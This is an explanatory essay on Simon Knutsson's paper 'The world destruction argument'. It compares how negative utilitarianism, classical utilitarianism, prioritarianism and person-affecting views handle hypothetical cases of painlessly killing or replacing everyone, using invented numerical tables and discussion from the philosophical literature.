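# Simon Knutsson's "The World Destruction Argument"

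## What is the world destruction argument, and what does Knutsson claim about it?

The world destruction argument is an objection to negative utilitarianism, the moral theory that our only duty is to minimise suffering. If someone painlessly killed everyone, no one would suffer afterwards, so the theory seems to imply that killing everyone would be right. Many philosophers have taken this as a strong reason to reject negative utilitarianism. Simon Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, calls it the most common argument against the theory. He argues that it gives no reason to prefer classical utilitarianism or its close relatives, because they also imply that killing everyone could be right, for instance if happier beings would replace us.

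Knutsson posted a first draft on his website in September 2017. The philosophy journal *Inquiry* accepted the paper in July 2019, published it online on 29 August and printed it in 2021, so citations give either 2019 or 2021. Knutsson was a doctoral student at Stockholm University under Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, and he lists both among the philosophers who have endorsed the objection.

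### The two theories

Both theories are forms of consequentialism, the view that an act's results make it right or wrong, and both measure results in well-being. Positive well-being is what is good for an individual, and negative well-being is what is bad for them. In *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995) associate positive well-being with pleasure, satisfaction and happiness, and negative well-being with suffering, displeasure, frustration and unhappiness. They apply the terms to single moments and whole lives, and to sentient animals as well as people. Knutsson mostly writes "suffering" for negative well-being.

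He defines each theory by a criterion of rightness, a condition that an act meets if and only if it is right:

- **Negative utilitarianism:** an act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to a smaller sum of negative well-being.
- **Classical utilitarianism:** an act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to a greater sum of positive minus negative well-being.

Knutsson calls the second theory "traditional utilitarianism". He thinks it matters little whether "leads to" means actual or expected results. He has individual agents in mind, since the comparison might be quite different for a state or a world government.

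The criteria can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent has three options, and these invented figures give all the happiness and suffering that would follow from each.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering | Happiness minus three times suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 100 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Make life calmer and duller | 50 | 30 | 20 | −40 |
| Kill everyone painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

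Under classical utilitarianism, it is right to leave things alone, because that option has the greatest balance, 60. Only the suffering column counts under negative utilitarianism, so the right option is the one in the last row, where suffering is zero.

The final column shows a weak form of negative utilitarianism, which gives moral weight to happiness but less than to suffering. The strong form, which Knutsson assumes throughout, gives happiness no weight. Toby Ord distinguishes four versions in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). His "absolute" version is Knutsson's strong form. On the lexical version, happiness counts, but no amount of it can outweigh even the smallest amount of suffering. On the threshold version, this holds only for suffering beyond a certain amount. The weak version has something like an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. The objection can still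 apply to a weak theory. In the table, killing everyone comes out best once suffering counts for more than two and a half times as much as happiness.

### The objection step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument looks like this:

1. According to negative utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to a smaller sum of suffering.
2. Someone could be in a position to kill everyone painlessly, where every other option would leave more suffering in the future.
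3. So negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right for this person to kill everyone.
4. It would be wrong for this person to kill everyone.
5. So negative utilitarianism is false, or at least much less plausible than it first seemed.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps. They also imply that if every alternative leaves more suffering, killing everyone is the only right act and therefore a duty. Step 2 is partly a matter of fact, and defenders of the theory dispute whether such a situation would ever arise. Step 4 is a moral judgement about a case, and the argument's force comes from most people's confidence in that judgement. Anyone can make the same kind of argument against a theory other than negative utilitarianism by finding a situation in which that theory makes killing everyone right.

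### From Hedenius to Ord

Knutsson traces the argument to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against his own view in his 1955 book *Fyra dygder* ("Four virtues"). Hedenius was not quite a negative utilitarian. According to Knutsson (2016), he thought that happiness and suffering both had moral weight, that things other than well-being also had value, and that some evils were so bad that no amount of good could counterbalance them. Petersson's study of his ethics, *Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi* (2009), reports two further ideas from the same book that help explain how he came to the objection. Hedenius thought that the rule against murder was only approximately right, since in rare cases refraining has worse effects than the murder would. He also thought that we must give up a moral norm if its implications turn out to be inhuman. His own view was an obvious one to test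 this way, because it had no firm ban on killing and held that nothing could make up for some evils. Hedenius seems to have concluded that his consequentialism needed some modification and a narrower scope, but on Knutsson's reading he never finalized the modified theory.

The English version came three years later, in R. N. Smart's (1958) *Negative Utilitarianism*, a two-page note in the journal *Mind*. Smart was replying to Karl Popper, who had proposed that we aim at the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. Smart named this principle negative utilitarianism. He then imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. The people alive at the time would otherwise have suffered at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is bound to reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism implies that the ruler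 has a duty to use it. Smart thought we would surely regard using it as wicked.

Popper was harder to criticise because he had proposed two other principles besides minimising suffering, which were to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny. Smart answered that these two are not basic principles, as minimising suffering is, because they can be justified fairly easily by something further (tyranny, for example, leads to misery in the long run). Even if they were basic, he thought, anyone who took minimising suffering seriously would override them in favour of Smart's "benevolent world-exploder". Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, later wrote in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that charity should keep us from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian in this sense.

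R. N. Smart found negative utilitarianism equally unconvincing on murder and abortion. It implies that killing most people would reduce suffering, because the toothache and illness ahead of them outweigh the pain of a brief stabbing. Positive utilitarianism, he wrote, "does better in these matters", because it also counts the enjoyment that the killing would destroy. Knutsson's paper in effect disputes this comparison at length.

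Knutsson's list of later endorsers includes J. J. C. Smart, Rem B. Edwards, Mario Bunge, David Heyd, Arrhenius and Bykvist, Ord, and Torbjörn Tännsjö. Their support is a little weaker than the list suggests. Knutsson notes that Heyd wrote only about collective suicide and ceasing to have children, and that Tännsjö only "appears" to endorse the argument, since he mentions it shortly before rejecting the idea that suffering takes absolute priority. Arrhenius and Bykvist describe themselves as members of the negative utilitarian family and favour a weak form.

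Ord is the clearest example of what Knutsson objects to. He writes that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", since this would involve little suffering compared with everyday life. He says that most of us want humanity to continue because we see some positive value in it, a reason that a strict negative utilitarian cannot give. In the same essay, he calls himself very sympathetic to utilitarianism, "carefully construed". Knutsson replied that Ord should have either left the argument out or explained why his own form of utilitarianism was less vulnerable to it.

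### An objection about killing

Ord's essay also contains a separate objection that is easily confused with this one. Imagine a utopia without suffering, whose people are about to lose nearly all their joy, leaving muzak and potatoes as their only mild pleasures. You can prevent the loss. Strong negative utilitarianism is indifferent between the two outcomes because neither contains any suffering, and Ord thinks you would have to be crazy to agree. No one dies in this example, so the theory's fault here, if it has one, is that it gives happiness no weight.

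Knutsson treats the world destruction argument as a separate objection about violence and the acts of killing and destroying. He quotes Ord's phrase about violent means as typical, and says that for some sixty years such phrases have helped to "paint a picture of the negative utilitarian as a dangerous fanatic". So he asks how objectionable it is for a theory to imply that killing everyone is right, and mostly leaves aside whether the theory weighs happiness and suffering correctly. He also prefers to speak of killing everyone, which he finds simpler and more realistic than speaking of destroying the world. The change in wording makes little difference, because on both theories only well-being has value in itself.

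Classical utilitarianism counts happiness in full, so it would have a clear advantage if the complaint were only that negative utilitarianism neglects happiness. But like negative utilitarianism, it has no rule against killing. Under classical utilitarianism, a killing is wrong only when some other act would have led to a better balance of well-being.

The critics may not have separated the two complaints in this way. R. N. Smart calls the ruler's act wicked and, in the next sentence, suggests defending that verdict by pointing to the lost enjoyments. Ord also appeals to the positive value of humanity's future. Readers who think the loss is what makes the act so terrible will find the two complaints hard to separate, and Knutsson allows that they are connected.

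### The replacement argument

The replacement argument is a counterpart to the world destruction argument that targets classical utilitarianism. Dale Jamieson (1984), in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, reported that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism, the version of classical utilitarianism that adds up everyone's well-being, because of this argument and the Repugnant Conclusion. The Repugnant Conclusion is that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. The replacement argument purports to show, in Jamieson's words, that "a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive", provided that they are replaced with equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived.

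The criterion of rightness explains why. Suppose that leaving the present population alone would lead to a balance of 60, as in the table, and that killing and replacing everyone would also lead to 60. If no other available act would lead to a higher balance, both acts are right because neither has a better alternative. If killing and replacing everyone would instead lead to 61, it is the only right act of the two. R. N. Smart's defence doesn't help here, because the replacements make up for all the enjoyment that the killing destroys.

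Knutsson says the academic literature has barely mentioned this argument since 1984, while authors have kept citing the similar argument against negative utilitarianism. This is an informed impression, since he gives no citation count. His remark applies only to the version in which everyone dies, and he cites work on smaller cases, such as replacing farm animals or infants.

### What Knutsson claims

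Knutsson calls objections of this kind "elimination arguments", whether or not the beings killed are replaced, and he collects five of them, two against negative utilitarianism and three against classical utilitarianism. He argues that they are at least as persuasive against classical utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism, so the world destruction argument is no reason to reject negative utilitarianism in favour of classical utilitarianism. Critics who disagree need a different argument, or need to show in more detail than they have so far that their own theory is less vulnerable to these objections.

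He expects the same result for prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is. He also sketches a mixed theory that values beauty alongside well-being and treats courage as a virtue. Someone could object that this theory requires us to destroy the world and replace it with a happier and more beautiful one, so long as a courageous person could do it. Knutsson aims the thesis at readers choosing among theories of roughly this type, and he leaves moral views that firmly ban killing the innocent out of the comparison.

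The claim is comparative, so someone could accept it and still hold that killing everyone would always be wrong, and that both theories are false because they imply otherwise. Knutsson says he finds it appealing to give happiness no moral weight, but his thesis doesn't depend on that view.

Within days of the paper's online publication, Richard Ngo (2019), in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, introduced it on the Effective Altruism Forum as a discussion of an objection to standard utilitarianism, and asked utilitarians whether they accepted the implication. Magnus Vinding, a writer on the ethics of suffering whom Knutsson thanks for comments on the paper, replied on 7 September that Knutsson was arguing that the replacement objection is roughly as plausible as the world destruction argument, not that it is plausible. If a classical utilitarian dismisses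 replacement because acting on it would wreck cooperation with others, or because it would be overconfident to stake everything on one theory, a negative utilitarian can say much the same about world destruction. Ngo agreed the next day and said he had not meant to suggest that Knutsson endorsed the objection in absolute terms. Vinding's "roughly as plausible" is slightly milder than the paper, where Knutsson writes "at least as persuasive" and says that he personally finds the implications of classical utilitarianism more objectionable.

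In the same discussion, Knutsson added that philosophers usually state such theories as criteria for everyone's acts, not as advice to people who accept them. Saying that a sensible utilitarian would never kill everyone therefore doesn't answer an elimination argument. We can picture a dictator who has never heard of consequentialism and is about to act out of hatred, and still ask whether the act would be right by the theory's criterion.

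## Which theories imply that killing everyone could be right?

The five elimination arguments that Knutsson collects all come from earlier writers, and each rests on a case in which someone is able to kill everyone. Two of the cases concern negative utilitarianism:

- **Elimination:** Someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth. Hedenius and R. N. Smart raised this case.
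- **Paradise with Suffering:** The world has become a paradise, but some suffering, possibly mild and brief, would remain. Someone can kill everyone there instantly and painlessly. Knutsson cites "The Pinprick Argument" (2005) by David Pearce, himself a negative utilitarian.

The other three concern classical utilitarianism:

- **Traditional Utilitarian Elimination:** If humans or sentient life continue to exist, the future will contain more suffering than happiness. Someone can painlessly kill all humans or all sentient beings on Earth.
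- **Suboptimal Earth:** Someone can kill us all and replace us with new beings, such as genetically modified organisms, brains in vats or sentient machines. The future sum of well-being would be greater, though perhaps only slightly.
- **Suboptimal Paradise:** The world has become a paradise with no suffering at all. Someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have more well-being in total, again perhaps only slightly more.

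Knutsson argues in a footnote that Traditional Utilitarian Elimination does not require the beings now alive to be miserable. He is answering J. J. C. Smart, who thought that a classical utilitarian would blow up the world only if, like Schopenhauer, they believed that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy. Suppose that the present generation would add 10 to the balance of happiness over suffering, and that all later generations together would subtract 30. By the classical measure, killing everyone now would then be better than going on, even though people today are happy. The replacement cases do not require pessimism about the future at all.

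The cases also don't depend on enormous numbers or superhuman well-being. In an appendix cut from the paper, Knutsson considers the objection that our intuitions about the cases are unreliable because we cannot grasp so many beings or such high well-being. He replies that a negative utilitarian could say the same about the scale of future suffering, and that one can restate the cases with fewer beings and ordinary human levels of well-being.

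### Right, or a duty?

In describing the cases, Knutsson says only that the killing would be right, meaning that no alternative is better. It would be a duty only if every alternative were worse. The table gives the verdicts for an agent whose only options are to do what the case describes or to leave everyone alone.

| Case | Classical utilitarianism | Negative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Wrong if the future would hold more happiness than suffering | A duty if the future would hold any suffering |
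| Paradise with Suffering | Wrong | A duty |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | A duty | A duty |
| Suboptimal Earth | A duty | A duty if the new beings would suffer less in total than we would, wrong if they would suffer more |
| Suboptimal Paradise | A duty | Permissible if the new beings would never suffer, otherwise wrong |

In Suboptimal Paradise, neither the present inhabitants nor the successors who would replace them suffer, so negative utilitarianism permits either killing and replacing the inhabitants or leaving them alive. Classical utilitarianism requires killing and replacing them, because that would produce more happiness.

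Classical utilitarianism has one advantage in the table. A future with more suffering than happiness must contain some suffering, so negative utilitarianism also requires the killing in Traditional Utilitarian Elimination. But in Paradise with Suffering, negative utilitarianism requires killing everyone and classical utilitarianism does not. Classical utilitarianism is alone in favouring killing everyone only in cases where those killed would be replaced.

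Such a case needs replacements who would have both more happiness and more suffering than we would. These figures are invented, not Knutsson's:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let everyone live | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Kill everyone without replacement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Classical utilitarianism requires the agent to kill everyone and replace them with new beings, while negative utilitarianism requires the agent to kill everyone without replacing them. The two theories rank the options in opposite orders, with letting everyone live second on both, so what the agent should do depends heavily on which options are available. If the only way to kill everyone also brings the new beings into existence, classical utilitarianism still requires the killing, but negative utilitarianism requires the agent to let everyone live.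 If replacement is impossible, negative utilitarianism requires the killing, and classical utilitarianism requires the agent to let everyone live.

### Prioritarianism

Knutsson doesn't work through a case to test his expectation about prioritarianism. A common way to state the theory is to take each person's lifetime well-being, apply a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, and add up the results.

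Suppose, in another invented example, that the world contains one person, who would reach a lifetime well-being of 49 if left alone. That life would have a value of 7. If instead someone painlessly kills this person when their well-being so far totals 25, and a successor then has a life with a well-being of 9, the two lives have values of 5 and 3. Their combined value is 8, so it is better to kill and replace the person, even though total well-being falls from 49 to 34.

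Classical utilitarianism would forbid this killing, since the successor would need a well-being of more than 24 to make up for the loss. On the square-root view, anything above 4 is enough. The first person is already well off, so going from 25 to 49 adds only 2 to the value of their life. A new life starts from zero, where each unit of well-being adds the most value. At least in this simple form, prioritarianism is more vulnerable to replacement arguments than classical utilitarianism.

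Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, can also favour killing everyone without replacing them. Suppose everyone now alive is about to die anyway, and only two people would live after them, one with a well-being of +5 and the other −4. If a prioritarian counts negative well-being double, those two lives have a combined value of −3, so it is better to prevent them by killing everyone now. Under classical utilitarianism their combined value is +1, so humanity should go on.

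A prioritarian could object that the theory is about how to distribute well-being among a given set of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* first presents it for outcomes that all contain the same individuals, and discusses changing populations later, as a separate problem. Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, argues that the simplest formulation is untenable when populations vary, and proposes several revised ones.

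But the problem may be hard to avoid. In the square-root example, a smaller total of well-being spread over more people ranks above a larger total enjoyed by fewer. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, argues that prioritarianism doesn't directly imply this result, but that prioritarians are implicitly committed to principles for comparing populations of different sizes, and that these principles do imply it when combined with the prioritarian ranking for a fixed population. A prioritarian could instead give priority to people who are badly off at a particular moment, whatever the rest of their lives is like. A newcomer would then have no special advantage, though replacement by much happier beings could still rank best.

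### Theories that are not purely consequentialist

Knutsson's mixed theory values well-being, beauty and courage, but adding beauty and courage does little to rule out killing everyone. Beauty affects which replacements would be an improvement, since a happier but uglier world might not be better. Courage puts almost no limit on killing, because a person can kill courageously. A virtue such as justice might rule the killing out, if no just person would ever kill the innocent, but the theory would then in effect contain a ban on killing.

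On 9 September 2019, Knutsson wrote in Richard Ngo's forum thread that it was a mistake to discuss only utilitarianism or consequentialism. Some non-consequentialist views also allow killing for the sake of a greater goal. If such a view gives huge importance to the far future, what happens to the few billion people on Earth may be a minor consideration.

Views with an absolute side constraint against killing the innocent do not imply that killing everyone could be right. A side constraint is a moral rule that limits what people may do even for the sake of a better outcome, and an absolute one has no exceptions. Someone who accepts this constraint can agree with a classical utilitarian that the world would be better with happier beings in our place, and still deny that anyone may kill us to create them. But the constraint also forbids killing one innocent person to save a billion others.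 Many philosophers find that too strict and think the constraint can be overridden when the stakes are high enough.

Whether this weaker kind of constraint still forbids the killing depends on what can override it. Suppose we may kill innocent people only if the gain is at least a thousand times the loss, and new happy lives count as gains. If killing everyone would destroy a future with a balance of 40, a replacement population with a balance of 40,000 would be enough to permit it. Another version might allow killing only to prevent harm. No amount of happiness among new beings could then justify killing everyone, but preventing a great deal of suffering still might.

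### Other ways of counting lives

Some utilitarians accept replacement. In the same thread, Michael St. Jules, who writes about population ethics on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested several alternatives for those who don't. One is average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average lifetime well-being of everyone who ever lives. Another is critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's lifetime well-being before adding up the results. On both views, a happy person's early death lowers that person's contribution, and even quite a good new life can fail to make up for the loss.

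The one-person example shows how much protection this gives. The person would reach 49 if left alone and dies at 25 if killed. The table gives the well-being successors would need to exceed for the killing to count as better, assuming a critical level of 10 and no one else in the world.

| View | One successor | Each of ten successors |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritarianism (square root) | 4 | 0.04 |
| Classical utilitarianism | 24 | 2.4 |
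| Critical-level utilitarianism | 34 | 12.4 |
| Average utilitarianism | 73 | 51.4 |

So average and critical-level utilitarianism only raise the level of well-being that each successor must have for the killing to be right. With enough successors, that level falls almost to 49 on the average view, which is the level the first person would have reached. On the critical-level view it falls almost to 10, so a large population of successors could each be much worse off than the person who died to make room for them.

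Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Presentism counts only the people alive at the time of the choice. Necessitarianism, in its narrow form, counts only the particular people who will exist whatever the agent does. Our replacements belong to neither group, so on these two views no amount of happiness for them can justify killing us. Both views therefore rule out replacement as long as the people now alive have good lives ahead of them.

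Other person-affecting views do not. In a later survey, *Repugnance and replacement*, St. Jules compared many theories on a choice among three futures. The numbers are each individual's lifetime well-being.

| Future | 8 billion people now alive | 1 trillion future humans | Artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| A+ | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10 trillion at 1 |
| B | 10, because someone kills them early | Never born | 11 trillion at 10,000 |

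Presentism and narrow necessitarianism favour A+, which is best for the people now alive. Average utilitarianism, critical-level utilitarianism and several person-affecting views favour B. St. Jules had suggested one of these person-affecting views in 2019 as a way to avoid the problem.

It comes from Christopher Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*. On his view, an outcome harms people to the extent that their well-being in it falls below the highest level they reach in any available outcome, and the right option is the one with the least total harm. People who already exist are the same individuals in every outcome. Future people are harder to compare because different choices lead to the births of different people. Meacham pairs as many of them as possible across outcomes and treats each pair as one person. An extra happy person who isn't paired with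 anyone doesn't count in favour of an outcome.

In the one-person example, this blocks replacement. Killing the person causes 24 units of harm and letting them live causes none, no matter how happy the successor would be. The result changes if there would have been future people anyway. Suppose the person would reach a welfare level of 49 if allowed to live and would have a child at level 40, while killing the person would lead to a different child at level 65. The two children form a pair, so letting the person live leaves a child 25 units below the possible level. Killing the person causes only 24 units of harm, so it is a duty. When the same number of people ever live in each of two outcomes, Meacham's view requires exactly what classical utilitarianism requires.

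The survey favours a two-step view based on the work of the economist Partha Dasgupta. An agent first rules out any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people, then picks the remaining outcome that is best for those who will exist in any case. Among the three futures, the agent picks A. The first step rules out A+ because B has the same number of people and is better, and A is better than B for the people now alive. But this protection for existing people depends on the outcomes containing different numbers of people. In the example with the two children, both outcomes contain two people, and the total is 89 if the first person lives and 90 if someone kills them. If totals decide which outcome is worse, the first step rules out letting the person live. A narrower version avoids this by comparing only outcomes with exactly the same individuals.

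Blocking replacement can also make a theory more likely to support elimination without replacement. Meacham gives no weight to creating happy people, but counts creating someone whose life is not worth living as a harm. Suppose that the person who would live on to 49 would have two children, one at +100 and one at −30. On Meacham's theory, letting this happen causes 30 units of harm, while killing the person at 25, so that neither child is born, causes 24. The killing is therefore a duty. A classical utilitarian would find it wrong, since it reduces the total from 119 to 25. Presentism has the same weakness if its defenders amend it to count bad future lives but not good ones, as St. Jules suggests they could.

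Meacham discusses a milder form of this objection, that we would have to stop having children and let humanity die out. One of his replies is that we could judge harm by a person's expected well-being. If nobody can tell which child will have the bad life, each has an expected well-being of 35, neither counts as harmed, and the killing is wrong. This reply doesn't help when the agent knows a particular life will be bad.

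On Meacham's theory, extinction can be best even when every future life would be good. Meacham gave an example in a forum comment to capture a worry raised by Michelle Hutchinson. Three future people could have welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3, or 2 each, or never exist. In each of the first two futures, someone is one unit worse off than their partner in the other, so only the empty future is free of harm. The people now alive fare equally well in all three, so the example involves no killing. But with enough future people, these small harms would add up to more than the harm of killing everyone now alive. St. Jules had recommended the theory in 2019 partly because it seemed to avoid antinatalism, the view that we should not create new people, although the later survey calls it "implausibly antinatalist".

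## Are the implications worse for negative utilitarianism?

Classical and negative utilitarianism both imply that killing everyone could be right, so a critic who prefers the classical theory needs to show that this implication is worse for the negative one. Utilitarians have long dealt with similar examples on a smaller scale, such as a doctor who could kill one patient and use her organs to save five others. Some reply that the killing is less objectionable than it looks. Others say that it would hardly ever be the best act in real life, or that a good utilitarian would have a character that rules it out. Knutsson applies each reply to the elimination arguments and asks whether it defends classical utilitarianism better than negative utilitarianism.

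### Counting the scenarios

Classical utilitarians can point out that their theory recommends killing everyone in only some of the situations where someone could do it. Knutsson answers that negative utilitarianism has limits too, since it forbids killing and replacing us if the replacements would suffer more than we would. Classical utilitarians might then say that their theory recommends killing everyone in fewer scenarios. Knutsson finds this too unclear to assess without a way to count possible scenarios. We can imagine endlessly many in which either theory recommends killing everyone, and the proportions depend on how we divide up the scenarios.

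The critic can still make one comparison without counting. If the only choice is between leaving everyone alone and painlessly and permanently ending all sentient life, negative utilitarianism always permits the killing, while classical utilitarianism permits it only sometimes. This comparison no longer holds once those killed can be replaced, because each theory then recommends some killings that the other forbids.

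### How bad the world is

A negative utilitarian can also argue that the end of the present world would be no great loss, because sentient beings on Earth fare terribly overall. Knutsson finds this very plausible. On human lives, he cites the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that they are much worse than we think and that biases distort our assessments of them.

Knutsson cites ratings by the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields, who scored the lifetime welfare of animals on US farms from −10 to 10. Norwood gave cows raised for meat a 6 and Shields gave them a 2. They roughly agreed on caged laying hens, at −8 and −7, but Norwood gave chickens raised for meat a 3 and Shields gave them −8. Shields gave fish −7. Knutsson stresses that the most numerous animals tend to get the lowest scores, but for meat chickens this is true only of Shields's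 ratings.

Knutsson calls the scores judgment calls and thinks Norwood's are too optimistic. Norwood had himself described the scores as "little more than judgment calls on my part" in an email exchange that Knutsson (2013) published. He had aimed for an average across animals but thought he might have ended up closer to the median. Slaughter hardly affected his scores because it takes up so little of an animal's life.

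The evidence that suffering outweighs enjoyment among wild animals is weaker than Knutsson's paper suggests. He relies partly on the argument that many species have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young, and cites a 1995 paper by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019), Zach Groff and Ng himself reported an error in that paper's model. The model assumes that strong feelings use up an organism's resources, so natural selection should limit them. If most animals are bound to fail and suffer, intense suffering would use up more resources, and selection should make it milder. The corrected model leaves open whether suffering or enjoyment predominates.

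Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, go further and argue that wild animals may often have good lives. Death by predation usually takes minutes at most, and shock may dull the pain. Browning and Veit think pessimists have neglected the pleasures of ordinary days, but they say that without better data both sides are relying on intuition. Lukas Gloor, in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026), warns against inferring too much from the corrected model. Hunger has to stay unpleasant, however common it is, to keep an animal foraging. A baby sea turtle will probably die young, but it needs a working sense of pain for the decades it will live if it survives. Gloor recommends either staying uncertain or studying the lives of particular animals.

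Even if Knutsson is right about the world, it is hard to see how this favours negative utilitarianism. If life on Earth contains more suffering than happiness, a classical utilitarian can also say that its end would be no great loss. And the argument does not help negative utilitarianism in Paradise with Suffering, where life is wonderful.

### Pictures of the future

Describing what the killing would bring about or prevent could also make it seem less terrible. Knutsson quotes the classical utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who wrote in a Swedish newspaper in 2016 that we should step down if wiser and happier beings could take our place. Tännsjö expects genetically improved humans to come first and artificial intelligences later. He imagines a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot".

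Knutsson replies by presenting the negative utilitarian view. He cites the historian Edward Peters, who wrote that late twentieth-century torture could cause far more pain than earlier methods, and he finds it easy to imagine that future torture will be much worse. He asks why we should not step down and spare the victims.

Both pictures depend on the idea of stepping down, which sounds voluntary. Knutsson notes that, as far as he knows, Tännsjö has not endorsed killing people to replace them, and may have something peaceful and gradual in mind. In Richard Ngo's forum thread, Wei Dai proposed a voluntary variant in which almost all humans have become utilitarians and choose to give way to beings with greater well-being. Michael St. Jules replied that this was not nearly as repugnant, since they would be acting on their own beliefs and not necessarily harming others. An attractive picture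 of our successors may persuade us that replacement would be good, but it does little to justify killing people who refuse.

### Killing as the lesser evil

Knutsson thinks the best defence for a negative utilitarian may be that killing everyone is regrettable but the lesser evil. He argues that killing to prevent more bad things is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when someone puts down an injured animal, a police officer shoots a person who is about to kill members of the public, or soldiers kill in war to prevent further violence. A classical utilitarian can't offer this defence for killing us and creating successors who would suffer more than we do but enjoy far more happiness. Knutsson doesn't think creating happiness is enough to justify such a serious act.

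The contrast has some force. Few people think anyone may kill a contented person so that a happier one can be born, while many accept some killings that prevent a disaster. But Knutsson's examples don't cover people who have done nothing wrong and want to live, and killing everyone would mean killing billions of them. When we put down the injured animal, we assume it is better off dead, and we think the police officer may shoot because the gunman is a threat to others.

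In *Self-defense*, their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Parry and Frowe (2021) distinguish lesser-evil justifications for killing from liability justifications. On a lesser-evil justification, the greater good overrides a person's right not to be killed, whereas on a liability justification, the person has no such right in the circumstances. Killing a would-be murderer in self-defence saves one life and ends another, so the number of lives saved can't justify it. It is permissible because the attacker is liable to be killed. Many soldiers in an unjust war may be similarly liable, but humanity in general isn't.

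The better comparison is with an innocent bystander. According to Jeff McMahan's chapter *The Limits of Self-Defense*, killing a bystander as a side effect of self-defence is justifiable only if the death is substantially less bad than the harm it prevents. Saving one other life would normally not be enough. The deaths in the elimination cases are intended, and many philosophers think intended killing is even harder to justify. Parry and Frowe also report a widespread intuition that we owe compensation to people we harm on lesser-evil grounds, but if someone killed everyone, nobody would remain to pay or receive it.

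A terrible enough future might still meet McMahan's condition. If a painless end were the only way to spare humanity centuries of torture, some people would accept it as the lesser evil. But in Paradise with Suffering, billions of people who love their lives might die to prevent one pinprick. Negative utilitarianism requires this because it doesn't count a painless death as a harm in itself. So Knutsson's defence works for some versions of Elimination but not for Paradise with Suffering, the kind of near-perfect world that later critics have used against the theory. Classical utilitarians can also use the defence in Traditional Utilitarian Elimination, one of their own cases, where the killing prevents a future with more suffering than happiness.

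The comparison also depends on whether we can trust our intuitions about killing. Tännsjö thinks that the doctor ought to kill the one patient if there are no bad side effects, and that our resistance comes from an evolved reluctance to use physical force. In Ngo's thread, a commenter, Halstead, argued that it is a mistake to judge moral theories by intuitions about particular cases. If Halstead is right, the elimination arguments fail against both theories. To favour one theory, a critic would need to show that our intuitions are more reliable about killing to reduce suffering than about killing to improve the overall balance, or the reverse. In the appendix he cut from the paper, Knutsson says he knows of no argument for either claim.

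### If positive well-being does not exist

Knutsson's last point is that reducing suffering may be all that matters in the end. A classical utilitarian can say the same about maximising the balance of well-being. Knutsson mostly leaves that dispute aside, but he explains that he gives no moral weight to positive well-being because he thinks it doesn't exist and never will.

Knutsson holds that nothing is good for an individual in itself, though many things are bad. On his view, someone who recovers from an illness is better off than if they had stayed ill, but only because they are closer to a state in which nothing is wrong. He accepts pleasure in one sense used by the ancient Epicureans, as tranquillity and freedom from pain and worry, but he doesn't think any experience has a quality that lifts it above neutral. If he called a spa visit pleasant, he would mean that it had fewer bad aspects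 than his usual experiences. He reports that even at major accomplishments he has mainly felt relief, sometimes mixed with excitement about what to do next.

Many people would say their own lives contain plenty of counterexamples. Knutsson allows that they may be misremembering their experiences or observing them inaccurately, but he doesn't rely on this. He thinks the disagreement is partly about what to call an experience, and is unsure what more anyone can say. In a later draft, Knutsson (2022) defends a similar idea, that undisturbedness is the highest level an experience can reach, against supposed counterexamples. Vinding (2022) closely examines the experiences that people call positive, and also argues that suffering has no positive counterpart.

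Suppose Knutsson is right. For any act, let P be the amount of positive well-being that would follow and N the amount of negative well-being. Under classical utilitarianism, we should maximize P − N. If P is always zero, this means minimizing N, which is the negative utilitarian criterion, so the two theories always recommend the same acts.

The table applies this to the earlier example in which they ranked the options in opposite orders.

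| Option | Suffering | Balance with happiness | Balance if happiness does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let everyone live | 60 | 40 | −60 |
| Kill everyone without replacement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 100 | 100 | −100 |

Killing and replacing everyone was the best option under classical utilitarianism. If there is no happiness, that option becomes the worst, and classical utilitarianism instead requires killing everyone without replacing them. Suboptimal Paradise becomes impossible, because nobody could have more well-being than people who never suffer.

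So the claim can't show that negative utilitarianism has less objectionable implications than classical utilitarianism, because it makes their implications identical. It also undermines the lesser-evil comparison, where Knutsson objected that classical utilitarianism would have us kill to create happiness. The theory never recommends this if there is no happiness to create. We could still ask what the theories would imply if happiness existed, but that sets the claim aside. A negative utilitarian who wants to keep the contrast has to say that happiness is real but doesn't matter morally, which is harder to believe for anyone who thinks their own happiness is good for them.

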